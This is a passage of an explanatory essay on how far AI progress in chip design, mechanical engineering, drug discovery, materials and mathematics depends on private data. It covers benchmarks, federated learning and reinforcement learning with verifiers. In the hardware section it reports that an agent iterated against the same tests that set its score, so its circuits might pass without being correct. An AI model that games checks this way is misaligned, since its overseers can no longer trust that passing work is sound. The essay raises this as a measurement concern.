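Software engineers publish far more of their working record. Public repositories on sites such as GitHub hold the code of millions of programs, along with every change, the reviewers' comments, bug reports and tests. A model can learn from these records how a complaint led to a fix, and anyone can run the tests to check the fix.

Chip designers also write code. They describe a digital circuit in a language such as Verilog, simulate it, and use other programs to turn the description into a physical layout. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that this code makes up only a small fraction of public repositories and that much design knowledge stays inside firms. The paper introduces CVDP, a test of hardware design built for the chip company NVIDIA. SWE-bench, a well-known software test, drew its problems from bug reports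 that programmers had already resolved in public. Pinckney and colleagues could not find enough good hardware repositories to do the same, so about 35 engineers wrote 1,313 problems from scratch, of which 783 passed quality checks.

The imbalance also affects how models reason. The lines of an ordinary program run one after another, while the parts of a circuit work at the same time. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that models treated Verilog as if it ran in sequence. One agent wrongly concluded that cutting the number of dependent lines would shorten the slowest path through a chip. They suspect that models pick up this habit from all the software in their training data. The agent corrected its mistakes once it received timing reports from the design tools, so the gap in its knowledge made the work slower and more expensive but did not stop it.

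A mistake that reaches the finished product is far more expensive to fix in hardware than in software. A software company can send out a patch, but a chip company has to make new masks, the stencils that print the circuit. A set of masks for the newest process costs an estimated $30 million or more. Checking a design often takes over half of a chip project's budget. The records of failures that engineers find during these checks are some of the most instructive a firm has, and it has little reason to publish them.

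### What NVIDIA's records taught a model

In *ChipNeMo*, Liu, Ene and colleagues (2023) measured what NVIDIA's private records add to a model. They collected 23.1 billion tokens from the company's internal systems. About half were design code, and the rest included 4.5 billion tokens of documentation, 2.4 billion of bug summaries and 2.3 billion of verification files. This is a large archive for one firm, but less than a thousandth the size of the largest disclosed training sets.

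They added a little public text and continued training Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on the mixture. This took about 1 percent of the computing Meta had used to train Llama 2. The table compares the result with the original model and with GPT-4, a much stronger model overall.

| Test (percent correct) | Llama 2 | ChipNeMo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about NVIDIA's own designs | 52.3 | 76.6 | 58.4 |
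| Questions about scripts for design tools | 64.9 | 73.9 | 77.4 |
| Questions about bug reports | 56.9 | 65.8 | 63.4 |
| Questions about circuit design in general | 67.0 | 71.7 | 79.0 |
| Writing Verilog from descriptions by people | 30.8 | 27.6 | 43.5 |

ChipNeMo gained 24 points on NVIDIA's own designs but only 5 on general circuit design, where GPT-4 stayed ahead. Although the model had trained on 5.9 billion tokens of NVIDIA's design code, its score for writing Verilog from people's descriptions fell slightly, and its score on a second set of Verilog problems rose only slightly. A smaller version improved a lot on both. At the largest size, therefore, training on the private records mainly improved the model's knowledge of NVIDIA, though it may also have improved skills that small exercises don't measure.

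The records mattered most for a design tool that NVIDIA had written for itself. GPT-4 and Llama 2 scored close to zero on even easy scripts for this tool, because even a capable model can't guess the names of commands in private software. A manual can supply those names. When Liu and colleagues let the models look up internal documents to answer engineers' questions, ChipNeMo's lead over Llama 2 shrank from 3.3 to 1.8 points on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 gained three times as much from the documents as ChipNeMo did, but ChipNeMo remained ahead, so training on the records still helped when the models could read them.

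### Current models on hardware tests

General models have since improved. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 34 percent of the CVDP problems that call for code when given a single attempt at each, the best result among the models Pinckney and colleagues tested. Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026), in *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, report 58.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 49.7 percent for GPT Codex-5.3.

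Part of that rise probably comes from an easier mix of problems. The newer scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 302, which suggests that the test left out three categories that need a commercial simulator. Those three were the hardest in 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 6 percent on one of them, writing the code that checks a circuit's output. It scored about 43 percent on the categories outside those three, so the like-for-like gain was about 15 points in less than a year.

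A much smaller model can come close to these scores by training with design tools. *RTL-Interact* (2026) reports 48.7 percent on CVDP for a model with 32 billion parameters, up 6.2 points from its score before reinforcement learning.

Models do far better still when they can keep trying. Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, had an agent running GPT-5.3 write a design, run the benchmark's tests, read the error messages and revise. Without help from an engineer, it eventually passed the tests for every problem in nine CVDP categories. On code completion, it passed 3 percent of the problems after one round and all of them after 82.

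However, the agent practised on the same tests that decided its score. Yu and colleagues warn that its circuits may pass those tests without being correct in general, and they recommend hidden tests for the final score. Their worry is reasonable, because hardware benchmarks often have weak tests. *GateTruth* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers planted bugs in 46 designs and ran the benchmarks' own tests on them. The tests caught a median of 74 percent of the bugs in a design, and only 61 percent among the designs with the most planted bugs. The audit could not cover CVDP, whose makers keep the reference solutions private to stop models from training on them.

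Agents still have plenty of room to improve on harder problems. According to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*, the best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored only 16.6 percent on a new benchmark from NVIDIA and the start-up ChipAgents. ChipAgents sells software for chip design and made the test difficult on purpose, so the score can't be compared with the CVDP results.

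It is also unclear how much of the progress was made without private data. 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that start-ups now sell AI companies chip-design tasks to train on, and that OpenAI is developing a specialised model with Synopsys, which makes design software. But nothing suggests that NVIDIA or its rivals have shared their design archives.

### Agents that design whole circuits

A benchmark problem covers a small part of a chip project. Verkor, a start-up, built its Design Conductor agent to do most of the project. Krishna and colleagues gave it a 219-word list of requirements for a simple processor, and 12 hours later it had a complete layout. It wrote the Verilog, tested it, found its own bugs and reworked the circuit to run faster. The processor's simulated clock speed was 1.48 gigahertz, a little below the target of 1.6, and its performance was about that of a cheap laptop chip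 from 2011.

Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* describes a processor that nobody had yet manufactured. Its layout relied on an academic model of a manufacturing process. The RISC-V instruction set is an open standard, so the underlying models may also have trained on similar processors. Krishna and colleagues think this objection is plausible but wrong, but they next tested the agent on a circuit with no known public example.

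In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave a new version of the agent a Google paper on TurboQuant and an existing program that implements it. TurboQuant compresses a language model's working memory. In 80 hours the agent designed an accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units and laid it out for a reconfigurable chip. Google had announced TurboQuant weeks earlier, and Verkor knew of no other hardware for it, so the agent could not have copied a finished design, though it could draw on public knowledge about accelerators in general. The largest test was short because Verkor had few servers for simulation.

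Public software made both projects possible by giving the agent correct answers to check against. For the processor, the agent compared its circuit with Spike, a free simulator of RISC-V chips, and for the accelerator it used the existing TurboQuant program. A firm with an original product often has no such reference, so it has to write down what the chip should do, which requires expertise. When Verkor left out one line about how many clock cycles an instruction may take, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. An experienced designer would have assumed the requirement. Krishna and colleagues concluded in March 2026 that experienced architects still had to guide the agent.

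Chip firms can use AI design agents without giving their designs to anyone. Synopsys is launching agents that work alongside customers' own models and data (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Its competitor Cadence says its agents will cut a typical five-week round of verification at NVIDIA to less than a day (Express Computer, 2026, *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design, powered by NVIDIA*). These claims come from the sellers, but if they are roughly right, secrecy mainly handicaps newcomers and doesn't prevent AI from speeding up chip design inside the firms that hold the records.

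Newcomers can get around that by working with an established firm. OpenAI developed its Jalapeño chip with Broadcom, and 虎嗅网 reports that the design was ready for manufacture in about nine months, compared with the usual 18 to 24. OpenAI presumably now has its own records of that project.

### Public collections of mechanical parts

Mechanical engineers work mostly with shapes, which they draw in computer-aided design (CAD) programs. The largest well-known research collection, the ABC dataset of 2019, has about a million CAD models that users of the program Onshape had made public. DeepCAD, a collection from 2021, has about 178,000 models, each with the sequence of steps that produced it. It includes only shapes that can be made by drawing flat outlines and extending them into solids, so it can include a plain bracket but not a turbine blade.

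The collections lack coverage more than quantity, and more shapes would not fix that. A CAD file for a bracket usually gives its dimensions, but it may not include the load, the alloy, the cost limit or the test in which an earlier version cracked. A model trained on a million such files could learn to draw plausible brackets without learning why one of them has a thicker rib.

### Prometheus

Jeff Bezos and the scientist Vik Bajaj founded Prometheus to overcome this shortage and build what Bezos calls an artificial general engineer. HotNews.ro's *Jeff Bezos explică de ce AI-ul actual nu poate construi obiecte fizice* reports that Bezos argues six of history's greatest physicists would have no idea how to build a toaster. Knowing Maxwell's equations would not help them, because engineering requires knowledge at a different level of detail.

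The physicists are a poor comparison for a language model, which was also trained on toaster patents, repair guides and heating-element catalogues. Verkor's accelerator is a counterexample too, since the agent designed it from a paper and a program. Bezos's argument is more convincing for jet engines, whose makers keep the equivalent details secret.

Prometheus started with $6.2 billion in November 2025. Hoffman (2026), in *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*, reported a $12 billion round in June 2026 that valued the company at $41 billion. That November, Bezos put the total at about $14.5 billion, which is less than the two amounts combined, apparently because the second round included some of the earlier money. The company then had about 250 employees.

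Bezos and Bajaj told Hoffman that Prometheus had test results from manufacturers they declined to name, and that it was working with some of them to improve the firms' processes. But Bajaj said, "We create that data for the most part ourselves". El Cronista reports that Prometheus has also recruited engineers near New Delhi to make accurate 3D models of components for engines and other equipment. The Decoder's *Jeff Bezos' AI startup Prometheus closes $12 billion round* reports that much of the money will go to computing, especially to generate data.

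*估值 410 亿美元，贝佐斯打造「物理世界的 OpenAI」* (宇航猿, 2026) describes a conference in California on 17 November 2026 at which Bezos and Bajaj gave more detail. Bajaj said the company's own physics simulations produce most of the data it needs to train its basic models, which greatly reduces its dependence on manufacturers' sensitive data. Bezos advised firms with unique data not to share them. He also said that some of the data do not exist. In precision casting, experienced workers still use their judgement to find cracks in X-ray images and to add insulation to parts of the mould. Many factories have no digital monitoring, so they have no record of this expertise to sell.

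The founders could also get industrial records by buying the firms that own them. El Cronista reported in February that they were planning a holding company with tens of billions of dollars to acquire manufacturers. By June they were discussing a $100 billion fund, according to Darik News' *Джеф Безос инвестира 12 милиарда долара в AI стартъпа Prometheus*. The stated aim is to profit from making these firms more efficient, but a buyer would normally gain control of their test records too. At the November conference, Bezos spoke of investing in some of the firms that use Prometheus's tools and working with thousands of others.

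He also said that the system designs analogue chips, radios and valves in 12 hours, work that used to take 10 to 20 people six to nine months. That is 5 to 15 years of one person's work. Blue Origin, his rocket company, is trying the tools in two projects. Prometheus has not published a test of these claims, and the reports of the conference give no specifications, measurements of finished devices or comparisons with designs by human teams. Without these, nobody outside the company can tell whether 12 hours produces a design ready for manufacture or a good first draft that engineers must spend months correcting.

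The one example with some detail is weak evidence. An engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter asked the system to redesign it in a single prompt. The system compared several types of aircraft and chose one with two rotors turning in opposite directions on one axis, much like the real helicopter. NASA has published a great deal about that design, so the system may have learned the answer from public sources.

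If Bezos's figures hold up, Prometheus is spending billions on data because it thinks public text is not enough for engineering. That would support the claim that progress in engineering depends on data that isn't public. But if Prometheus can make most of the data itself, manufacturers can't block progress by refusing to share theirs.

### Where simulation can replace test records

Simulation works best when engineers know the governing equations, have the computing power to solve them, and can measure all the inputs. Digital logic comes close to meeting these conditions. A simulator can reproduce exactly what a circuit should do for a given input, so an agent can generate as many test results as it needs. The remaining difficulty is choosing inputs that expose the bugs.

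Physical layout needs more private information. A chip's speed depends on its factory's transistors, and the factory shares its measurements of them only with customers who agree to keep them secret. Verkor used an academic substitute, so its processor would need a new layout before anyone could manufacture it. But a chip factory has a reason to share these data because it wants designers as customers, while an engine maker has no similar reason to give its crack records to a rival.

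Slow simulations are another limit. Yu and colleagues note that measuring a chip design's power, speed and area can take days or weeks per attempt, which makes 82 attempts impractical. Prometheus is training neural networks to imitate slow simulations, a method known as surrogate modelling. Accelerated Understanding, a start-up whose founders had discussed leading Prometheus, is taking a similar approach with a model that predicts physical phenomena instead of text, according to The Standard's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus*. A surrogate can be far faster than the simulation it learned from, but it also reproduces that simulation's errors.

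Nadeau, an engineering executive quoted by Observer, asks whether Prometheus is building a model that encodes the physics or an agent that uses existing simulation programs. According to the November account, it is doing both. The two need different data. An agent mainly needs examples of how engineers set up simulations and respond to the results, and running more simulations can't supply engineers' judgement about what to simulate.

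Small errors also matter more for some questions than for others. A common textbook formula for metal fatigue gives the number of load cycles N that a part survives at stress S:

N = C / S^m

C and m depend on the material, and m is often around 10. Suppose the actual stress at a corner of the engine bracket is 10 percent higher than simulated because the printed surface is rougher than the model assumes. The simulation may still be accurate enough to choose between two shapes, but the bracket's life would be shorter than predicted by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. A part with a predicted life of 26,000 flights would fail after about 10,000.

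An outsider can correct such an error by printing brackets and breaking them, without seeing the engine maker's files. Simulations reduce the number of tests needed by showing which designs are worth printing. Prometheus has leased about 9,300 square metres of industrial space in Oakland with a high-capacity power supply, which might allow it to do some of this printing and testing itself.

Records from years of use are harder to replace. Engineers can speed up a vibration test, but they can't be sure that a few weeks in a laboratory will reproduce ten years of heat, salt air and imperfect maintenance. An established engine maker has inspection reports from parts exposed to those conditions. A newcomer with a good simulator and its own test rig could design a promising bracket, but would have to buy those reports, allow a larger safety margin, or wait for its own parts to age.

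## Drug and materials research, where the value of private data has been measured

Structural biologists publish far more of their results than engine makers do. They study the shapes of proteins, the folded chains of small molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1971 researchers have put the shapes they find in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free public archive. Leading journals began to require this in the 1990s, so scientists had to share their data to get credit for a structure.

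Google DeepMind used the archive to train AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. The company announced it in 2020, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. Even now the archive holds only about 250,000 structures, according to Amsen (2026), in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*. This small collection was enough because the structures were accurate, came in a common format and covered a wide range of shapes. AlphaFold 2 also compared each protein with related sequences in public databases that held many millions of them. If laboratories had kept their structures private, DeepMind would have had to negotiate with hundreds of owners or repeat decades of experiments.

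### What the archive lacks

Most medicines are small molecules that attach to a protein. A drug designer needs to know where and how tightly a candidate molecule attaches, and whether it will reach the right part of the body without doing harm. Frank von Delft, a structural biologist at Oxford, told Amsen that there are "astonishingly little data" on how drugs and proteins interact.

Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* reports about 10,600 PDB structures that contain an approved or investigational drug. Apheris is a Berlin company that runs joint training projects for drug firms, so it has an interest in stressing the gap. The University of Oxford counts about 25,000 available structures of proteins with any relevant small molecule, a tenth of the archive.

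A model can score well on public tests and still have this weakness. AlphaFold 3, a later version that also models small molecules, places more than 75 percent of them within 2 ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of their true position on a public test called PoseBusters. OpenFold3, an open counterpart from Mohammed AlQuraishi's team at Columbia University, did so for only 29 percent on structures that five drug firms had kept private. The gap is large, but some of it may come from other differences between the models and tests.

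### Training together without sharing data

Drug firms have spent decades collecting the missing data, and they guard it because most of the molecules are not yet under patent. Federated learning lets them train a joint model anyway:

1. A coordinator sends every firm the same starting model.
2. Each firm trains its copy briefly on its own data and its own computers, which yields an update, a list of how much each parameter should change.
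3. The firms send only their updates to the coordinator, which averages them.
4. Every firm applies the average to its copy, and the cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

An update can still reveal the data used to produce it. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that uses one firm's update to guess whether the firm trained on a particular molecule. The guess is right more than 90 percent of the time, and a rival could use it to learn what kind of drug the firm is working on.

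Firms can prevent this by hiding each update behind random numbers that cancel out. Suppose firms A, B and C want to change one parameter by 0.3, 0.5 and −0.2. A and B secretly agree on the number 7, which A adds to its update and B subtracts. In the same way, B adds 4 and C subtracts it, and A adds 2 and C subtracts it. The coordinator receives 9.3, −2.5 and −6.2. It cannot work out any firm's update from these, but it can add them to get the correct total, 0.6. Oldenhof and colleagues added a further number known to all the firms but not to the coordinator, so that the coordinator could not read the total either.

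Some information still leaks. Every firm sees the averaged model and can work out that someone in the group has tested a given molecule, though not who. If one firm drops out, the others can compare the averages before and after and trace the difference to it. Contracts can address this by letting firms join or leave only in groups. Oldenhof and colleagues rejected a stronger technical safeguard, differential privacy, because the noise it adds made the model too inaccurate. The masking also makes it hard to tell whose data helped most, which complicates dividing the money if the firms want to sell the model.

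### Ten firms and 2.6 billion measurements

Oldenhof and colleagues built this system for MELLODDY, a European project in which ten drug companies trained models together between 2019 and 2022. The combined data held more than 2.6 billion measurements, covering 21 million molecules and 40,000 assays (Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues, 2023, *MELLODDY*). An assay is a standard laboratory test, such as one that checks whether a molecule blocks a certain protein. The firms had results for only about 0.3 percent of the possible pairs of molecule and assay, and the model was meant to predict the rest.

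The firms shared only the "trunk" of the model, which learned to describe molecules. Each firm kept a private "head" that turned those descriptions into predictions for its own assays, so no firm had to tell the others what it was testing for.

For comparison, each firm also trained a model on its own data alone, and the joint model did better for all ten firms. It was typically 4 percent better at sorting molecules into active and inactive, and 2 percent better at estimating how active they were. It could also make confident predictions for a 10 percent wider range of molecules.

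These percentages measure how far the joint model closed the gap between a firm's own model and a perfect one. If a firm's model scored 0.60 out of 1, a 4 percent improvement would bring it to 0.616. hdpharm's *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a specialist who took part in early discussions of the project, argues that the gains are useful in practice. An earlier assessment had found a 5.5 percent increase in confident predictions, which the post translates into 55,000 more usable predictions per million molecules. Most of these were predictions that a molecule would not work, which can save a chemist the trouble of making it but don't reveal a new drug.

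So much data added so little partly because each firm already had about 2 million molecules of its own, and Heyndrickx and colleagues found that the benefit of extra data was levelling off. The firms' assays also rarely matched, so one firm's results were only indirectly relevant to another. The gains were markedly larger for safety and for pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, changes and removes a drug), probably because different firms study much the same processes in those areas. Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, told Amsen that firms that contributed a lot of data didn't gain much, while those that contributed little gained more.

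MELLODDY therefore measured how much a company that already has a large private collection gains from its rivals' data. An AI company that starts with only public data might gain much more.

### Five firms and 20,000 structures

The five-firm test of OpenFold3 comes closer to measuring that gain, because the model had already trained on public structures. AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda trained it further on 20,167 private structures, which roughly tripled the amount of drug-related data. Apheris's *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how this worked. Each firm used 16 processors for about a month and sent updates of around 2 gigabytes, which Apheris's system combined after every ten training steps, at the pace of the slowest firm. Before training, the firms had to agree on file formats, quality thresholds and a way of choosing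 test structures.

Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* gives results for 1,056 structures that the firms had held back. The table also includes approximate scores for the best public models, calculated from the lead that Apheris reports over them.

| Model | Accurate contacts between protein and molecule | Molecule in the right position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before the extra training | 35.6% | 28.9% |
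| Best public model tested | about 41% | about 37% |
| OpenFold3 after training at five firms | 52.1% | 46.8% |

The jointly trained model also beat every version trained on one firm's data alone, so each firm gained from its rivals' structures. But a firm could have gotten nearly half of the 18-point improvement in placing molecules correctly by switching to a better public model. The test structures came from the same five firms as the training data, so the gain may be smaller for proteins that none of them has studied. The model still puts more than half of the molecules in the wrong place.

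If each further tripling of the data added another 18 points, reaching 90 percent would take about 400,000 drug-related structures, far more than these five firms contributed. That assumption is optimistic, since MELLODDY's returns diminished as its data grew.

Amsen said the plan would improve the public OpenFold3 for everyone. But the trained model belongs to the participating firms, and Inc. Russia reports that outside researchers cannot freely test it. The plan has therefore let the firms work around their own secrecy without helping anyone else.

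Work on a single protein may need very little data. In one example from Apheris, ten structures of one human enzyme were enough to correct where OpenFold3 placed a molecule, and the computing cost less than $100. A company with a few relevant structures of its own can do this without partners.

Eli Lilly is trying a different exchange with TuneLab, which it launched in 2025. Smaller companies get to use Lilly's prediction models and in return let Lilly train the models on their data. The models will initially predict how the body handles a drug and whether a firm can manufacture it. By April 2026, Amsen reports, more than 600 companies had applied and Lilly had accepted about 50. Aliza Apple, who heads TuneLab, says improving the models is "the entire premise of the project", but the figures published so far measure participation rather than gains in accuracy.

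### From better predictions to more medicines

Private data gave a 10-point lead over anything trained on public data in predicting how a drug sits in a protein. A shortage of data clearly limits progress on this task and may be the main constraint, though better methods also help. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, announced a system in February 2026 whose accuracy impressed other scientists. The company has published so little about how the system works, as Scientific American notes, that outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from data. Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, trained an open model on about 2.8 billion protein chains. Researchers have used it to design new proteins that bind their targets in the laboratory as tightly as medicines do. Designing a protein is a different problem from designing a small molecule, but some drugs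 are proteins.

Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues (2026), in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, argue that the limiting factor is how well separate collections fit together, not the amount of data. Cancer registries, for example, use several systems to record how far a tumour has spread, and one of them lets staff enter missing information as a negative finding. A model trained on the pooled records would learn that some advanced cancers were mild. The obstacle is real, but the five firms in the OpenFold3 project overcame it for protein structures once they had decided to cooperate.

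The larger limit is that predictions like these affect only the start of drug development. Aled Edwards heads the Structural Genomics Consortium, which makes research on proteins public. He told Amsen that inventing a medicine takes 10 to 20 years and that AI may cut the first year to six months. Singhera and colleagues put the average for cancer drugs at 14 years, so saving six months would shorten that by less than 4 percent.

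Private data could matter more if they helped firms choose drugs that pass human trials. By Singhera and colleagues' figures, 35 percent of cancer drugs pass the first phase of trials, 21 percent of those pass the second and 56 percent of those pass the third, so 4.1 percent pass all three. If better predictions raised the second-phase rate to 30 percent, about 6 percent would pass all three, over 40 percent more than now. MELLODDY's larger gains on safety tests are encouraging, but those tests used laboratory samples. Nobody has shown that pooling firms' records makes a drug more likely to work in patients, so for now the trials themselves look like the main limit on new medicines.

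### Experiments that failed

Even a complete archive of published results would be misleading training data, because scientists mostly publish what worked. Suppose a chemist tries 100 recipes for a crystal and publishes the 20 that succeed. A model trained on those 20 could fit its training data perfectly by predicting that every recipe works, but that prediction would be wrong for 80 of the 100 recipes the chemist tried.

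In *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) typed up thousands of attempts to grow crystals from metal compounds and organic molecules, including unpublished failures, from laboratory notebooks at Haverford College. They used these records to train a model to predict which recipes would work. In tests with organic ingredients that the laboratory had not used before, the model's recipes succeeded 89 percent of the time and those chosen by experienced chemists 78 percent. The study didn't compare the model with one trained only on successes, so it doesn't isolate what the failures contributed.

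Old notebooks are also biased, because they record only what chemists chose to try. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by members of the same group, found that chemists kept returning to a few familiar ingredients, with 17 percent of the available ingredients of one type appearing in 79 percent of the published compounds. Models trained on a small set of randomly chosen experiments did better than models trained on a larger set that people had chosen. For this kind of chemistry, a newcomer who runs a few hundred random experiments could be better off than one who buys an established laboratory's notebooks.

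Drug firms now use failures on a far larger scale. Most of MELLODDY's 2.6 billion measurements came from quick screening tests, in which the great majority of molecules do nothing, and adding these measurements improved the predictions. In September 2026, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson began training a joint model to predict how tightly molecules bind. According to Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind*, the screening data include very many molecules that the firms have confirmed do not bind, and the final models are due in early 2027.

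Outsiders rarely see such data. Firms are often unwilling to share even failed compounds, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, and the detailed toxicity results they send to regulators are usually not public either.

### Measuring it again

If owners won't release old data, someone else can sometimes make new data. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that it may be better for companies to generate data together and publish it than to do more complex federated learning. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, in which Pfizer, the Structural Genomics Consortium and others are measuring how proteins interact with billions of small molecules. They will make the results public.

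The British project OpenBind has the clearest target. It uses robots to prepare samples and the Diamond Light Source, a particle accelerator near Oxford that produces intense X-rays, to find out how molecules bind to proteins. According to Diamond Light Source's *Diamond will host a pioneering AI-driven drug discovery consortium*, OpenBind is to produce more than 500,000 structures in five years, twenty times as many as scientists had collected in the previous fifty years. The government offered up to £8 million, or at most £16 per structure, so the money presumably covers only the start of the project.

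OpenBind's first data release, in May 2026, contained 800 measurements that had taken seven months (Diamond Light Source, *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone*, 2026). Meeting the target would require about 8,300 structures a month, roughly 70 times that pace. The project hopes other facilities will join. In August, it released 717 more structures and a new model, OpenBind-0 (Colbert, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, 2026).

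OpenBind-0 trained only on the PDB, so it was a test of existing public data. Its accuracy depended heavily on the protein. For an enzyme from a virus that causes hand, foot and mouth disease, at least one of its top 25 predictions was right for 92 percent of the molecules. For the enzymes that copy the genes of the dengue and Zika viruses, the figure was below 10 percent. Those enzymes are flexible and unlike most proteins in the training data, and models often put the molecule in the wrong place. Further training on structures of the same protein helped in some cases but not others, so a few relevant records are not always enough. Steering the model away from chemically impossible shapes raised its success rate on another set of structures from 48 to 61 percent without any new data.

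Investors are funding automated laboratories that they hope will produce data faster. Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, formerly of Google DeepMind, raised $300 million in 2025 for Periodic Labs, which plans to have AI plan experiments on new materials and robots carry them out. The founders argued that such laboratories would also record failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish. The investment firm Flagship Pioneering founded Lila Sciences in 2023 and unveiled it in March 2025 with $200 million in funding. Lila covers biology and chemistry as well as materials.

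Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported that an earlier automated laboratory, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials, partly because its software had mistaken known compounds for new ones. A model trained on the software's labels would have learned these mistakes, which experienced chemists had to correct.

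The US government is trying to make better use of data it has already paid for. In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to connect its supercomputers, robotic laboratories and decades of federal research data on one platform. The order set deadlines of 120 days for a plan to bring in datasets and 270 days for a first demonstration on at least one scientific problem. The platform is to offer controlled access to approved users, with rules to protect secrets and commercial property. It could give AI developers data they have never had, but unlike the PDB, it would not let anyone download the data.

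## How models gain knowledge by trial and checking

An automated laboratory gets new data by running experiments. A language model can generate its own training data far more cheaply if a program can check its work. In reinforcement learning, this program, called a verifier, scores the model's attempts at a task, and training favours the attempts that score well. People still supply the tasks and the verifier, which together make up a training environment, and AI companies buy many of these environments from outside suppliers. The method is now standard, and Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists it as one of three main ways to improve a model after pretraining.

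### One update, step by step

A widely used version comes from *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem whose answer is 204. The verifier gives a mark of 1 to every attempt that ends in 204 and 0 to the rest. Two attempts are correct, so the mean mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. The relative score of an attempt with mark r is:

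A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make every token in the correct attempts a little more likely and every token in the wrong ones a little less likely, in proportion to these scores. Each correct attempt has three times the weight of a wrong one because there are three times as many wrong attempts. If six of the eight had been correct, the weights would be reversed, and training would mostly discourage the two mistakes.

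The program can't identify which step made an attempt succeed. If a correct attempt includes a pointless detour, the detour becomes more likely. Over thousands of problems, though, detours turn up about as often in wrong attempts as in correct ones, so their effects roughly cancel out. Useful habits, such as checking an answer by a different route, turn up more often in correct attempts, so they become more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model this way without first training it on worked solutions. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

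If a model attempts a problem eight times and every attempt fails, all the attempts get the same mark and the model learns nothing from them. A model with a 25 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will succeed at least once in eight attempts about 90 percent of the time. That figure falls to about 8 percent if the chance per attempt is 1 percent, and to less than 1 percent if it is one in a thousand. Developers can make more attempts or give partial credit, but pretraining still has to bring the model close enough to succeed occasionally.

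### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the general case for this kind of learning in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that can improve a strong model. They add that imitation is limited however much data remains, because human data can't include theorems or technologies that nobody has thought of yet. An agent's own experience has neither limit. As the agent improves, it can attempt harder tasks, which improves its data.

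One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more. They expect later agents to learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, to act in the world directly, and to reason in ways that people don't. They also want rewards to come from measured results. For example, a bracket would be judged by shaking it on a test rig until it cracks, rather than by an engineer's opinion of its drawing.

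The best precedent is Go. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself for three days, without any human games, and then won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. But a computer can simulate Go exactly, millions of times, while a bracket is tested on a physical rig. Silver and Sutton's measured rewards would give an agent the right goal for the bracket, but would not speed up the tests.

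### Mathematics

Mathematics offers the strongest evidence that models can get past the limits of public text. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems with known answers. The best model scored about 5 percent in July 2025, when Tier 4 was new. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13 percent. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98.

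These scores come from two versions of the test. systems-analysis.ru reports that Epoch AI revised Tier 4 in June 2026, leaving 43 problems, of which 41 are private and count towards the main score. GPT-6 Astra therefore appears to have missed one of those 41. The original had 48 problems, so the revision is unlikely to explain much of a 90-point rise.

A leak is also an unlikely explanation. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those problems and 55 percent of the ones OpenAI had never seen.

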